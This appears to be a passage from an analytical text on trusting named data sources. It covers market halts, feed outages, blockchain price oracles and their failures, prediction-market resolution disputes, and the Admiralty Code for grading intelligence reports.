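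Cancelled trades gave market participants another reason to be cautious. If a firm buys a share at $5, resells it at $20 a minute later, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it doesn't have. Participants told the two agencies they feared outcomes like this.

The effect on the market depends largely on whether firms pause separately or together. Suppose ten firms do equal amounts of buying. If each paused in 1% of minutes for unrelated reasons, the chance of all ten pausing in a given minute would be 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. But the firms watch the same prices, so one sharp fall can make them all pause. Like the two supplier records behind one login, their pauses are not independent.

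Pausing also makes the price worse for the firms still buying. Suppose steady selling pushes the price down 1% a minute while all ten firms are buying, and 2% a minute when only five are. Five firms pause once the price has fallen 2%, and the other five once it has fallen 5%.

| Time since selling began | If firms pause | If nobody pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Down 2%; five firms leave | Down 2%; ten firms buying |
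| 3½ minutes | Down 5%; the other five leave | Down 3.5%; ten firms buying |
| After that | No ordinary buyers | A slower fall, with ten firms buying |

The figures are invented for illustration. The second group of firms treats a 5% fall as evidence that something is wrong. But part of that fall happened only because the first group left, so the second group is partly reacting to other firms' caution as if it were news.

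The five-second pause in the futures market worked differently because it stopped everyone from trading, including sellers. When a single firm stops trading, the market loses a buyer while the sellers remain. CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, urged regulators to require similar brief pauses across markets. The recovery after 2:45:33 supports that advice, although one recovery can't show how much the pause contributed.

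Regulators largely took this approach. Within weeks of the crash, they approved a trial rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes on all US exchanges if its price moved 10% within five minutes. They extended it in September and wrote clearer rules for cancelling trades. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes. From 2013 a system called limit up-limit down replaced the trial rule. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, typically 5% either way for large companies, and triggers a five-minute pause if the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

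Coordinated pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, the new system paused trading more than 1,200 times. Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds. Firms work out what such a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds, so when one of those shares is paused, everyone who trades the fund loses a source for its value.

### 22 August 2013: the feed stops

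On 22 August 2013, the processor for Nasdaq-listed shares failed after an early sign of trouble that morning. eWeek's *NASDAQ Trading Halted by Technical Issue* records an interruption from about 10:57 to 11:03 a.m., after which Nasdaq declared the system normal at 11:45. The feed went down at 12:03 p.m., according to a letter to the SEC from Angel, a finance professor who also sat on the boards of two rival exchanges. Trading stopped at 12:14 and resumed at 3:25, 35 minutes before the close, according to HandWiki's *August 2013 NASDAQ Flash Freeze* (2022).

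Nasdaq used its regulatory power to halt trading in its listed shares everywhere, so even firms with working direct feeds had to stop. InvestmentNews' *Glitch shuts trading in stocks, options on Nasdaq* (2013) put the number of listed companies at 3,200, including Apple and Intel, and reported that the halt extended to dozens of other venues. Automated systems had little to decide once the halt began, but in the 11 minutes before it, each firm had to work out whether a silent feed meant that nothing was trading or that the feed was broken.

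The trouble began when NYSE Arca connected to and disconnected from the processor more than 20 times, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*. IR Magazine's *NASDAQ trading outage caused by ‘unprecedented events’* (2013) reports that Arca's traffic rose to 26 times its normal level and included many incorrect quotes, and that flaws in the processor's software then prevented a switch to the backup. "Our backup system did not work," Nasdaq's chief executive, Bob Greifeld, said in City AM's *Nasdaq blames software bug for its three-hour trading shutdown*. The backup was meant to be a second source, but a software flaw allowed it to fail along with the first.

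The halt lasted three hours, partly because Nasdaq had to do more than repair the feed. It had to clear old quotes from the processor, and it planned five minutes of quoting without trading so that firms could see fresh prices before acting on them. If it had just switched the feed back on, programs might have treated bids from noon as current. Angel thought it appropriate to take the time to reopen properly, but wanted much better communication during outages.

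The main regulatory change was Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014. It requires exchanges and processors to test their systems, maintain backups and report serious failures. They must also plan to restore the most critical systems, including consolidated feeds, within two hours of a wide-scale disruption. The SEC had proposed the regulation before the outage, which became a good example of why it was needed.

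At 1:07 p.m. on 30 October 2014, a processor run by the New York Stock Exchange failed, and trading continued until the backup took over, according to Themis Trading's *SIP Crash* (2014). Firms that had paid for direct feeds could still see the market, which put anyone who relied on the consolidated feed alone at a disadvantage. Keeping the market open instead of halting trading seems acceptable for a short outage with a working backup, but it would have been much harder to defend for three hours.

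### 23 April 2013: a false report from a real account

The 2013 outage was obvious, but four months earlier a false report had made prices fall while every exchange and feed was working properly. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, one of the world's largest news agencies, to report two explosions at the White House and say that President Obama was injured. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

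The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 145 points, or 1%, in about three minutes. The companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Agency staff and the White House quickly said the report was false, Twitter suspended the account, and prices had recovered by about 1:13.

It is unclear how much of the selling came from programs that read the message. Some firms fed news and social media into their trading systems, and Bloomberg had begun to show tweets on its terminals earlier that month, but people can also sell within a minute. Once prices started to fall, programs that tracked only prices could sell or withdraw from the market in response, which made the hackers' claim affect their trading indirectly. Someone who checked the market to confirm the message would have seen prices dropping, but the drop was not evidence that the message was true, because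 the message itself had caused it.

The size of the fall doesn't support the common claim that the episode proves trading programs treat any report as true. The Dow fell about 7% on the first day of trading after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a real attack on the White House would have had a similar effect, a 1% fall would be consistent with traders giving the report about a one in seven chance of being true (1/7 × 7% = 1%). That estimate may have been too high, since hackers had recently taken over several other news organisations' accounts, but it was well short of certainty. A share price can move part of the way towards a doubtful claim, whereas the payment agent has to either send the €10,000 or keep it.

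Sellers could have checked the claim quickly. An attack on the White House would have had many witnesses, and the agency's own newswire, which did not depend on its Twitter password, carried no such story. But if the attack had been real, a seller who waited two minutes for confirmation would have got a much worse price. The delay hardly mattered for a small investor who planned to hold the shares for years.

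None of the safeguards created after 2010 applied to a fall this small. It was well inside the 5% bands, below the 7% fall that halts the whole market, and too small to justify cancelling trades. A trigger sensitive enough to catch it would also stop trading after ordinary economic news. The most direct fix was therefore at the source, and in May Twitter introduced an optional second login step so that a stolen password alone would no longer be enough to get into an account.

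### Pausing, switching feeds and trading on

A trading program that doubts its prices can stop, use another source, or continue. The table shows how these responses fared.

| Response | When it helped | When it failed or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| One firm pauses | It avoided trading on prices that might be false in 2010 | Many firms stopped for the same reason, leaving sellers with stub quotes |
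| The exchange pauses everyone | The E-Mini in 2010 | The 2013 halt also stopped firms with good data |
| Switch to direct feeds | The processor failure of October 2014 | Late data or false quotes from the exchange itself; firms that had no direct feed |
| Trade on | Investors who ignored the false report in April 2013 | The fund's selling program in 2010 |

Switching is the best first response when the fault lies in the consolidated feed, since the firm keeps its information and the market keeps the firm. It requires a second source bought and tested in advance, along with a way to tell which of the two is wrong. A direct feed that disagrees with the consolidated one may simply be ahead of it. Checking the time-stamps on both, or sending a small order to see whether the displayed price is real, can often settle the matter. Neither would have helped in April 2013, when all the feeds agreed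 on prices that a false story had moved. (Blockchain contracts that take prices from outside feeds face similar choices.)

For a firm acting alone, cutting the size of its orders is often better than stopping. In the example of ten firms, if each halved its buying after a 2% fall, the price would drop twice as fast, but there would still be a buyer at every stage. Smaller orders also limit the firm's losses if the data is false. Some firms did this during the crash, and the market might have held up better if more had.

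Operators of payment agents can run into the same collective problem. If a bank merger gives thousands of suppliers new account numbers, every agent that holds payments to changed accounts will hold them in the same week. Each company is right to wait for confirmation by phone, but the suppliers may be unable to answer so many calls, and those short of cash need the money on time. Operators could reduce the backlog by letting the agent pay small, regular invoices after a simpler check and keeping the phone call for large ones.

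## Contracts that act automatically on a named source

In 2010, a trading firm that doubted its prices could pause its programs while staff looked for the fault, but a lending contract on a blockchain has no staff to do this. The contract is a program that holds tokens for lenders and borrowers and applies fixed rules to them. It can't read data from outside the blockchain, so the people who set it up name an oracle, a service that copies outside facts, such as prices, to where the contract can read them. The contract then acts on whatever the oracle reports.

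### How a reported price becomes a sale

A borrower deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. Since the contract knows nothing about the borrower, the collateral is the lenders' only protection, and the contract limits how large the debt may grow in proportion to it:

loan-to-value = value of the debt / value of the collateral

Once a loan passes the limit, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. Aave's *Liquidations* describes this process for one of the largest lending programs. Automated bots compete to liquidate loans, often within seconds, and the borrower gets no warning call.

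In an example from Morpho, another lending program, debt is limited to 80% of the collateral's value. A borrower has $100 of collateral and owes just over $80. A liquidator repays the debt and takes collateral worth 1.06 times as much, or $84.80, for a profit of $4.80 before costs. The borrower keeps the remaining $15.20.

The oracle's price determines both when liquidation is allowed and how much collateral the liquidator gets, so a price that is too low hurts the borrower twice. Suppose the collateral is 100 tokens worth $1 each and the debt is $75, which is within the limit. If the oracle reports $0.90, the loan-to-value becomes 75/90, or 83%. A liquidator can then repay $75 and take 75 × 1.06 / 0.90 = 88.3 tokens. The borrower loses $13.30, even though the loan was within the limit at the true price. If the oracle's price is too high, the lenders lose instead, because a borrower can take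 out more than the collateral is worth and not repay.

### Medians, ages and limits

Chainlink, a major oracle provider, has several operators report each price and publishes the median, the middle value of the sorted reports. If five operators report 100, 101, 99, 100 and 1, the median is 100. The mean is 80.2, which would push the $75 loan to a loan-to-value of 94%.

If a second operator also reports 1, the median of 1, 1, 99, 100 and 101 is still 99, within the range of the honest reports. If a third does the same, the median falls to 1. An attacker needs to control three of the five operators to move the median outside that range, while a single false report can move a mean by any amount.

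This protection depends on the operators getting their prices from different places. Five feeds that copy one exchange count as one source, because if that exchange shows a price of 1, all five will report 1. Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model* describes the operators as independent, but says each monitors "one or more data providers". Independent operators may still use the same data, so whoever designates the feed should ask where they get it.

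Publishing every small movement would be expensive, so Chainlink's feeds update only when the price has moved by more than a set percentage or a set time, the heartbeat, has passed since the last update. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.5% and a heartbeat of one hour, a price could be 59 minutes old and still be within about 0.5% of the market. The errors add up when a contract combines feeds. Multiplying two feeds that are each 0.5% too high gives a price about 1% too high.

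A contract should also reject any price older than a set limit. The limit has to be slightly longer than the heartbeat, or the contract will reject good prices whenever the market is quiet. Some heartbeats last several hours, and if a feed fails just after an update, the contract can't distinguish it from a working feed in a quiet market until the limit passes. Chainlink advises applications to pause or switch to another mode of operation when a price is too old. This resembles the rule that lets a stock-trading firm bypass a failing exchange, but here the application's designers have to choose the time limit and write the check themselves.

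The remaining safeguard is a minimum and maximum price. In the code that the security firm Ackee published in *Chainlink Data Feeds*, the feed rejects any median outside these limits. The limits would block a report of 1 for a token worth 100, but they rely on the true price never moving outside them.

All of these checks are settings that people can change. Applications usually read a Chainlink feed through a fixed address that points to the program doing the calculation, and a group of keyholders can replace that program. The application then follows a new source without anyone changing the application itself.

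### Compound and the $1.30 dollar

DAI is a token designed to be worth one dollar. On 26 November 2020 it rose to $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange whose price the lending program Compound used. Borrowers who owed DAI then appeared to owe 30% more. For example, if someone had $150 of collateral and a debt of 100 DAI, their loan-to-value ratio would have risen from 67% to 87%.

The result was $88 million of liquidations, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations*, compared with $6.3 million in an earlier episode that July. It is still unclear why the price rose. FXStreet's *Compound’s compensation plan for liquidated users fails to reach consensus* (2020) mentions an error or a malicious attack, and discussion slides from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) list manipulation and a temporary fall in bitcoin as possible explanations.

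The oracle correctly reported that people were paying $1.30 for DAI on Coinbase. The mistake was to treat one exchange as authoritative on what DAI was worth everywhere. According to the slides, the price rose only there and on Uniswap, a blockchain-based exchange, so a median of many exchanges would probably have stayed near a dollar. Comparing Coinbase with Uniswap alone would have helped much less.

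Compound's token holders, who govern it by vote, rejected compensation by 681,290 votes to 212,952 in December 2020 but approved it in September 2021. Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021) set the payment at 8% of the 85,222,475 DAI that liquidators had repaid, or 6,817,798 DAI, to refund the liquidation penalty. At DAI's peak price of $1.30, a liquidator who repaid one DAI could take $1.40 of collateral, including the 8% penalty. Once DAI was back at $1, the borrower had given up $1.40 to clear a $1 debt, so the refund covered only 8 cents of the 40-cent loss.

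### Venus and the price that stopped falling

LUNA, the token of the Terra blockchain, fell from a high of almost $120 in April 2022 to fractions of a cent in May. Its Chainlink feed had a minimum price of $0.10, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, an anonymous report on the losses. At about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, the feed stopped at $0.107 while the market kept falling. The lending program Venus went on accepting LUNA at that price.

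Anyone could now buy LUNA cheaply and borrow against it as though it were worth $0.107. The Venus team said in a first statement that two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million (quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, 2022). The deposit was worth $24.6 million at the frozen price, so the loans looked ordinary. It was worth only $2.3 million at the market price of about $0.01, which left about $11.2 million of the loans uncovered.

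Venus Protocol later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million, across three accounts. The team noticed the price gap four hours after the feed stopped and paused the whole program at about 15:15. A one-hour limit on the price's age would have made Venus refuse the price from about 10:20, if the feed's heartbeat was short enough to allow that limit.

A stale price usually does harm because nobody has noticed the change. Here Chainlink had suspended the feed, but the contract could still read the last price and had no rule for handling a suspended feed. The team promised alerts, a fallback feed, and a pause on any individual market whose feed failed without a replacement. It also said that Venus's existing $15 million risk fund would cover the full loss over time. In a later design reviewed by the security company OpenZeppelin, Venus compares prices from several oracles and checks that they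 lie within set bounds before using them.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

The lending program Moonwell accepts cbETH, a token from Coinbase that stands for ether (ETH) earning interest. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH in February 2026, so its price in dollars was

(ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH) = 1.12 × about 1,964 = about $2,200

On 15 February, Moonwell activated a new oracle configuration that left out the second number. The contract treated the ratio of 1.12 as a price of $1.12. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, many borrowers lost most or all of their cbETH collateral as a result. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million.

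Liquidators repaid very little for the cbETH they took. If a borrower had one cbETH as collateral and owed $1,000, a liquidator could repay about a dollar and take the whole token, leaving $999 of debt without collateral. Other users borrowed cbETH, valued at $1.12 each, against almost no collateral. Moonwell was left with $1,779,045 of unpaid loans, including $1,033,393 owed in cbETH, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*.

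Within four minutes, a risk manager cut the borrowing limit for cbETH almost to zero. Liquidations continued because changing the oracle required a five-day process of voting and waiting. Such delays give users time to leave before a bad change takes effect, but this one also kept the faulty configuration in place. A sensible compromise would let a small group pause liquidations immediately but leave the choice of a new source to the slow procedure.

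Much of the coverage concerned AI. The code change that introduced the error listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and Protos called the oracle "vibe-coded", a term for software that people let an AI write with little checking. Rekt attributes four changes to Claude: handling negative numbers correctly, skipping an oracle that was already in place, removing an unused line, and adding a test that the reported price was above zero. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error, though none of these changes involves the missing multiplication.

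The reports establish that Claude worked on the change and did not catch the mistake. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, left four comments but also missed it, as did the human reviewers and the token holders, 99.1% of whose votes were in favour. The test that Claude added would have passed, because 1.12 is above zero. Mikko Ohtamaa, of the firm Trading Strategy, argued that ordinary automated tests should catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that here nobody had tested whether the price was plausible. That seems right, since comparing the new price with the old one before switching would have shown a fall of 99.9%.

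Moonwell had an earlier warning of this in November 2025, when its oracle valued another token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* (2025) reports that an attacker began borrowing against wrsETH within 30 seconds. After the February failure, Moonwell prepared a vote on repaying 181 affected users from its treasury and future fees, according to The Cryptonomist (2026).

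### When should a limit stop the contract?

A simple price limit would have prevented both Moonwell failures, but a limit helped cause the failure at Venus. The effect of a limit depends on what the contract does when the price crosses it. The Venus contract kept using the last price inside the limit, even though that price was false. If it had stopped lending against LUNA instead, the same limit would have protected it.

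Pausing liquidations can also cause losses, because collateral that really is losing value can fall below the debt during the pause, and the lenders bear the loss. It therefore makes sense to treat new loans and liquidations separately. When a price looks doubtful, a contract can block new loans with little harm. Pausing liquidations is harder to justify, and an implausible jump such as cbETH's is a better reason for it than a steep but ordinary fall.

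Even a well-chosen limit can fail if it is calculated from incorrect numbers. Aave caps the price of some tokens to stop anyone from inflating it, and calculates the cap from a past exchange rate and the date of that rate. In March 2026 the rate and date didn't match, and the oracle priced the token wstETH about 2.85% too low. Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, attributes about $26 million of liquidations to the error. An error this small matters to people who borrow close to their borrowing limit. For example, if the limit were 95% of the collateral's value, a loan at 93% would rise to 93 / 0.9715 = 95.7%.

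In May 2026, Compound's token holders arranged for an oracle to report a false price. The month before, attackers had taken about $292 million of a token called rsETH and used some of it as collateral for a loan on Compound. The token still had a normal market price, so the loan counted as healthy and the contract could not liquidate it. *Deep Dive* (SanSights, 2026) describes how the holders voted to let a group of keyholders set bounds on the oracle's price. The keyholders pushed the reported price below the market price, which made the loan eligible for liquidation. A recovery group then repaid the loan, took 12,427 rsETH worth about $29 million, and used the proceeds to help refill the reserve that the attackers had emptied. Afterwards the oracle went back to normal.

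Supporters saw this as responsible coordination in an emergency, while critics objected that a few insiders had decided the outcome. The critics have a point even if the cause was good, because although Compound couldn't freeze an individual account, whoever controls the reported price can decide whose collateral gets sold. Honest borrowers have to trust that the group won't use that power against anyone else.

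### A town captured on the map

Prediction markets also pay out based on a source named in advance. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. By mid-November 2025, the site had nearly 100 markets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025).

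One contract depended on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. The rules, reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, named a particular intersection, which would count as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map kept by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. It would make no difference if Russia later lost control.

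Someone then edited the map to show a false Russian advance. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance vanished from the map after the market resolved. ISW (2025) confirmed on 17 November that the edit was unauthorised, and apologised. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* adds that the institute removed the employee, and that some bettors stood to profit by as much as 33,000%.

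The timing and the profits make a betting motive plausible, but ISW's statement doesn't give one. The published evidence also doesn't show that the employee placed a bet or took money from anyone who did. 404 Media puts the change just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in New York, but ISW dates it to the following night.

The market was easy to exploit because its rules ignored any later loss of control, so a false advance had to stay on the map only long enough to settle the bet. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several of Polymarket's contracts named a backup source, the map from the Ukrainian project DeepState, but only in case ISW's map became unavailable. The backup therefore didn't apply when ISW's map was online but wrong.

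### A warm evening at the airport

Polymarket also takes bets on the daily temperature in Paris, and it settled them using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded by the station rose suddenly and then quickly fell. Bets on each of those days came to more than double the usual volume for that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

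France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings about one instrument and an analysis of the data. New Polymarket accounts had won large bets on both days.

| | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Map of Myrnohrad | An unauthorised edit showed a false advance, and ISW removed it | That someone made the edit to win a bet |
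| Paris temperature | The sensor recorded two unusual rises, some bettors won, and Météo-France filed a complaint | Whether anyone warmed the sensor, how, and whether the winners were involved |

News reports were not always so careful. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim used "suspected" in the headline of *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* but wrote in the opening sentence that a sensor had been tampered with. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) gave a hair dryer, a lighter and coincidence as possible explanations. The reports do not show that anyone used a hair dryer.

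If a bet depends on the day's highest temperature, one false reading can decide it, however accurate the others are. One false quote can likewise set the national best bid for a share. It would be much harder to rig the temperature bet by warming one instrument if the contract required the temperature to last for half an hour or used the median of several nearby stations.

French regulators have other concerns about Polymarket. In July 2026 the gambling authority ordered internet providers to block the site (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026). Polymarket announced in August that it had challenged the decision in court (24matins, *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer*, 2026).

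### The reward for corrupting a named source

Before people could bet on its readings, hardly anyone had a reason to falsify a thermometer at an airport. Naming it in a market created one. A bettor who buys N shares at a price of q dollars each, and can make the source report the winning answer with probability s, has an expected profit of

N × (s − q) − cost of tampering

A profit of 33,000% corresponds to a share price of about 0.3 cents. At that price, $300 would buy 100,000 shares and pay out $100,000. Even if tampering worked only one time in ten, the expected payout would be $10,000. A bettor might not find that many shares at that price, and buying them would push the price up. But the largest returns come from unlikely events, which are also the ones the source has to report falsely.

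How hard a source is to tamper with depends on how well it protects itself, regardless of how much money is bet on it. A market that settles on a thermometer reading could grow a hundredfold without anyone improving the fence around the thermometer. The source's track record doesn't help much either, because it comes from years when nobody could profit from an error. A source that never agreed to settle bets can hardly be expected to pay for guards. DeepState, the Ukrainian map project, publicly objected to Polymarket using its data for bets.

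The payment agent's supplier record has a similar problem. Once a company pays whatever account the record lists, fraudsters have a reason to manipulate the clerk who edits it. But the company owns the record and would bear the loss, so it can protect the record and has a reason to do so.

A market can also make its source more expensive to corrupt. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling markets on seven cryptocurrencies by their average price over a period instead of the price at one moment (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). Suppose the period is an hour and the price is $100. A trader who pushes it to $160 for the last minute would win a bet on the final price, but the average would rise only to (59 × 100 + 1 × 160) / 60 = $101.

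### Letting token holders decide

Votes can settle questions that no single source answers. Polymarket has long used a system called UMA for this. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, which they lose if they are wrong. If nobody objects within a short period, the outcome stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Those who side with the majority earn a reward, while the others lose some of their tokens.

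In many markets, the vote supplements the named source. The rules specify which map or website counts, and the voters decide what it showed and whether that meets the rules. Unlike a program that reads a single number, voters can deal with an ambiguous question or a website that has disappeared.

Corrupting a vote can also cost far more than warming a thermometer. If honest holders cast 20 million votes and a token costs $1, an attacker needs more than $20 million of tokens to outvote them, but can sell the tokens afterwards. If the price has dropped 30% by then, the attack has cost about $6 million, and it is profitable if the attacker can win more than that on the bets. Someone who already owns many tokens needs to buy fewer.

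The reward system can also penalize honest voting. A voter who is sure the answer is yes but thinks most others will vote no can expect to lose tokens by voting honestly. This does little harm when the facts are plain, because people can expect one another to vote for the truth. In a close case, voters do better by guessing what the largest holders will do.

Two disputes in 2025 illustrate the problem. In March, voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. About $7 million had been bet. A single holder reportedly cast around a quarter of the votes, and Polymarket refused refunds. The July dispute was over whether President Zelensky had worn a suit, in a market with more than $200 million of trading. Many news outlets had called his black jacket and matching trousers a suit, but the voters decided that it was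 not. Losing bettors accused large holders of voting for their own bets, but nobody has proved this.

A vote was probably the wrong tool for the minerals deal, since both governments would have announced a signature. A vote was more reasonable for the suit, because no registry decides what counts as a suit, although a better-written question would have avoided the dispute. For the map of Myrnohrad, a delay would have been simpler than a vote or a better question. ISW removed the false advance before its normal work began on 16 November, so requiring the intersection to stay red for two days would have kept the edit from affecting the outcome, with little inconvenience to honest winners.

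Lending contracts can't wait that long, because collateral that is losing value may not cover the debt two days later. They depend much more on having several independent prices from the start.

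## How intelligence services grade sources, and the Curveball case

Intelligence analysts also want several independent sources for a claim, but they seldom meet the people who supply their information. An officer in the field writes up what an informant said, and an analyst elsewhere has to decide how much to rely on the report. Many services therefore give each report a two-character grade to guide that decision, so whoever assigns the grade does part of a designator's job.

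### A letter and a number

NATO's grading system is called the Admiralty Code because John Godfrey devised it around the time of the Second World War, when he was running British naval intelligence. A letter rates the reliability of the source, and a number rates the credibility of the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
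| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible (in older versions, confirmed by other sources) |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter mostly reflects the source's past record, while the number depends on how well the claim fits other information. F and 6 are not the worst grades, since a new informant gets an F for having no record to judge, and a claim gets a 6 if there is nothing to compare it with.

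NATO tells officers to choose the letter and the number independently. Suppose a harbour pilot whose reports have been right for ten years says that a warship is in port, but aerial photographs from the same hour show an empty berth. That report is an A5. A smuggler who has often sold false stories says that the ship has left, and the photographs agree, so that report is an E1. Averaging the letter and number would put both reports in the middle of the scale, even though the analyst should believe the smuggler this time and find out whether the pilot confused two ships or is now working for the other side. If the pilot made an honest mistake and clouds hide the port tomorrow, the analyst should again trust the pilot much more than the smuggler.

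### Most reports get a B2

In practice, officers rarely give grades like A5 or E1. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the graded reports, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2.

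Baker and Mace then had officers on an intelligence course grade reports for which the school had model answers. The officers' letter grades differed from the model answers about 15% of the time and their number grades 49% of the time. A flowchart of simple questions didn't help.

Some link between the two grades is reasonable. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a claim, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true, so a report from a usually reliable source is probably true. But then the number adds nothing to the letter, and a reader who treats it as a second opinion counts the source's record twice. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that officers may give a B2 because it is safe for them, since it presents the report as useful without sounding overconfident. When three reports in four share a grade,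 it does little to help an analyst choose between them.

### The same grade can mean 40% or 80%

Samet tested how 37 US Army captains, all close to finishing an intelligence course, understood the grades. In one task, the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps, and a separate report named each camp as the target. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later.

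In another task, they estimated the probability of an attack, given a single report with both grades. The table shows their average answers.

| Number | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

One step down in the number lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points on average, and one step down in the letter lowered it by about 7. By these figures, the smuggler's report has a 75% chance of being true and the pilot's has a 38% chance.

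The captains disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. When they saw only one of the two grades, their estimates ranged from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", and from 65% to 99% even for "completely reliable". With the payment agent's threshold of 80%, one captain would think a report from an A source justified acting, while another would think the agent should wait.

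The captains agreed much better on the order of the grades. Samet compared how every pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations in the table and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order.

Officers also found it hard to use the two scales independently. When Samet gave them a grade on one scale and asked how likely each grade on the other was, only ten of the 37 answered as if the two were unrelated. Two-thirds said they could not truly judge source and information separately. Even so, 31 of the 37 thought any problems came mainly from officers misusing the scales. Samet blamed the scales themselves, and the spread of answers among people who had just been trained to use them supports that view.

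### When the letter and the number disagree

Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked fewer than 60 professional analysts to judge how likely information was to be accurate from its grade. The analysts agreed less with one another, and with their own earlier answers, when a grade's letter and number conflicted. They also placed "cannot be judged" between the favourable and unfavourable grades, so they considered information from an unknown source more likely to be accurate than information from a source with a poor record.

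A larger study cast doubt on part of this. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public to rate six combinations of grades from 0 to 100, answering most of the questions twice. The 2023 measure of consistency tends to find smaller errors when both answers are near the end of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. With a measure that slightly penalises extreme answers instead, analysts were least consistent on A1 and E5 and most consistent on mixed grades such as A3. The 2023 data showed much the same pattern when the researchers rescored it this way.

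The choice of measure therefore seems to determine the result. The fairest comparison is probably between C3, where the grades match, and A5 or E1, where they conflict, because people give all three moderate ratings. In the 2023 data, answers were clearly more consistent for C3 than for E1, but not clearly more consistent than for A5. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

Kelly and colleagues showed more clearly that the wording of the question changes how much the source counts. When they asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts rated the report with the better letter higher in all three pairs that set a good letter against a good number. When asked how likely the information was to be accurate, analysts rated E1 above A5 and showed no clear preference in the other two pairs. The word "trustworthy" apparently made them think of the source, although the question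 was about the information. Accuracy was also the only rating that consistently predicted whether people would use a report.

### Would a single probability be better?

Samet proposed replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known about it. Services would still keep each source's track record, perhaps separately by subject, to help decide whom to ask. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, had already pointed out that numerical probabilities can be scored. If an officer gives a hundred reports a 70% probability, about 70 of them should turn out to be true, but nobody can say how many of a hundred "possibly true" reports should be true. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, had objected to the phrase because it sits in the middle of the scale as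 though it expressed particular odds, when almost anything is possible.

Other critics want better categories. Kelly and colleagues describe Icard's proposal for a nine-cell grid that rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This separates careless sources from liars, though both can get an E under the Admiralty Code. The difference matters because liars choose which way to mislead, while careless sources make mistakes in all directions. Mandel and Irwin have also suggested having several people grade each report and combining their judgments.

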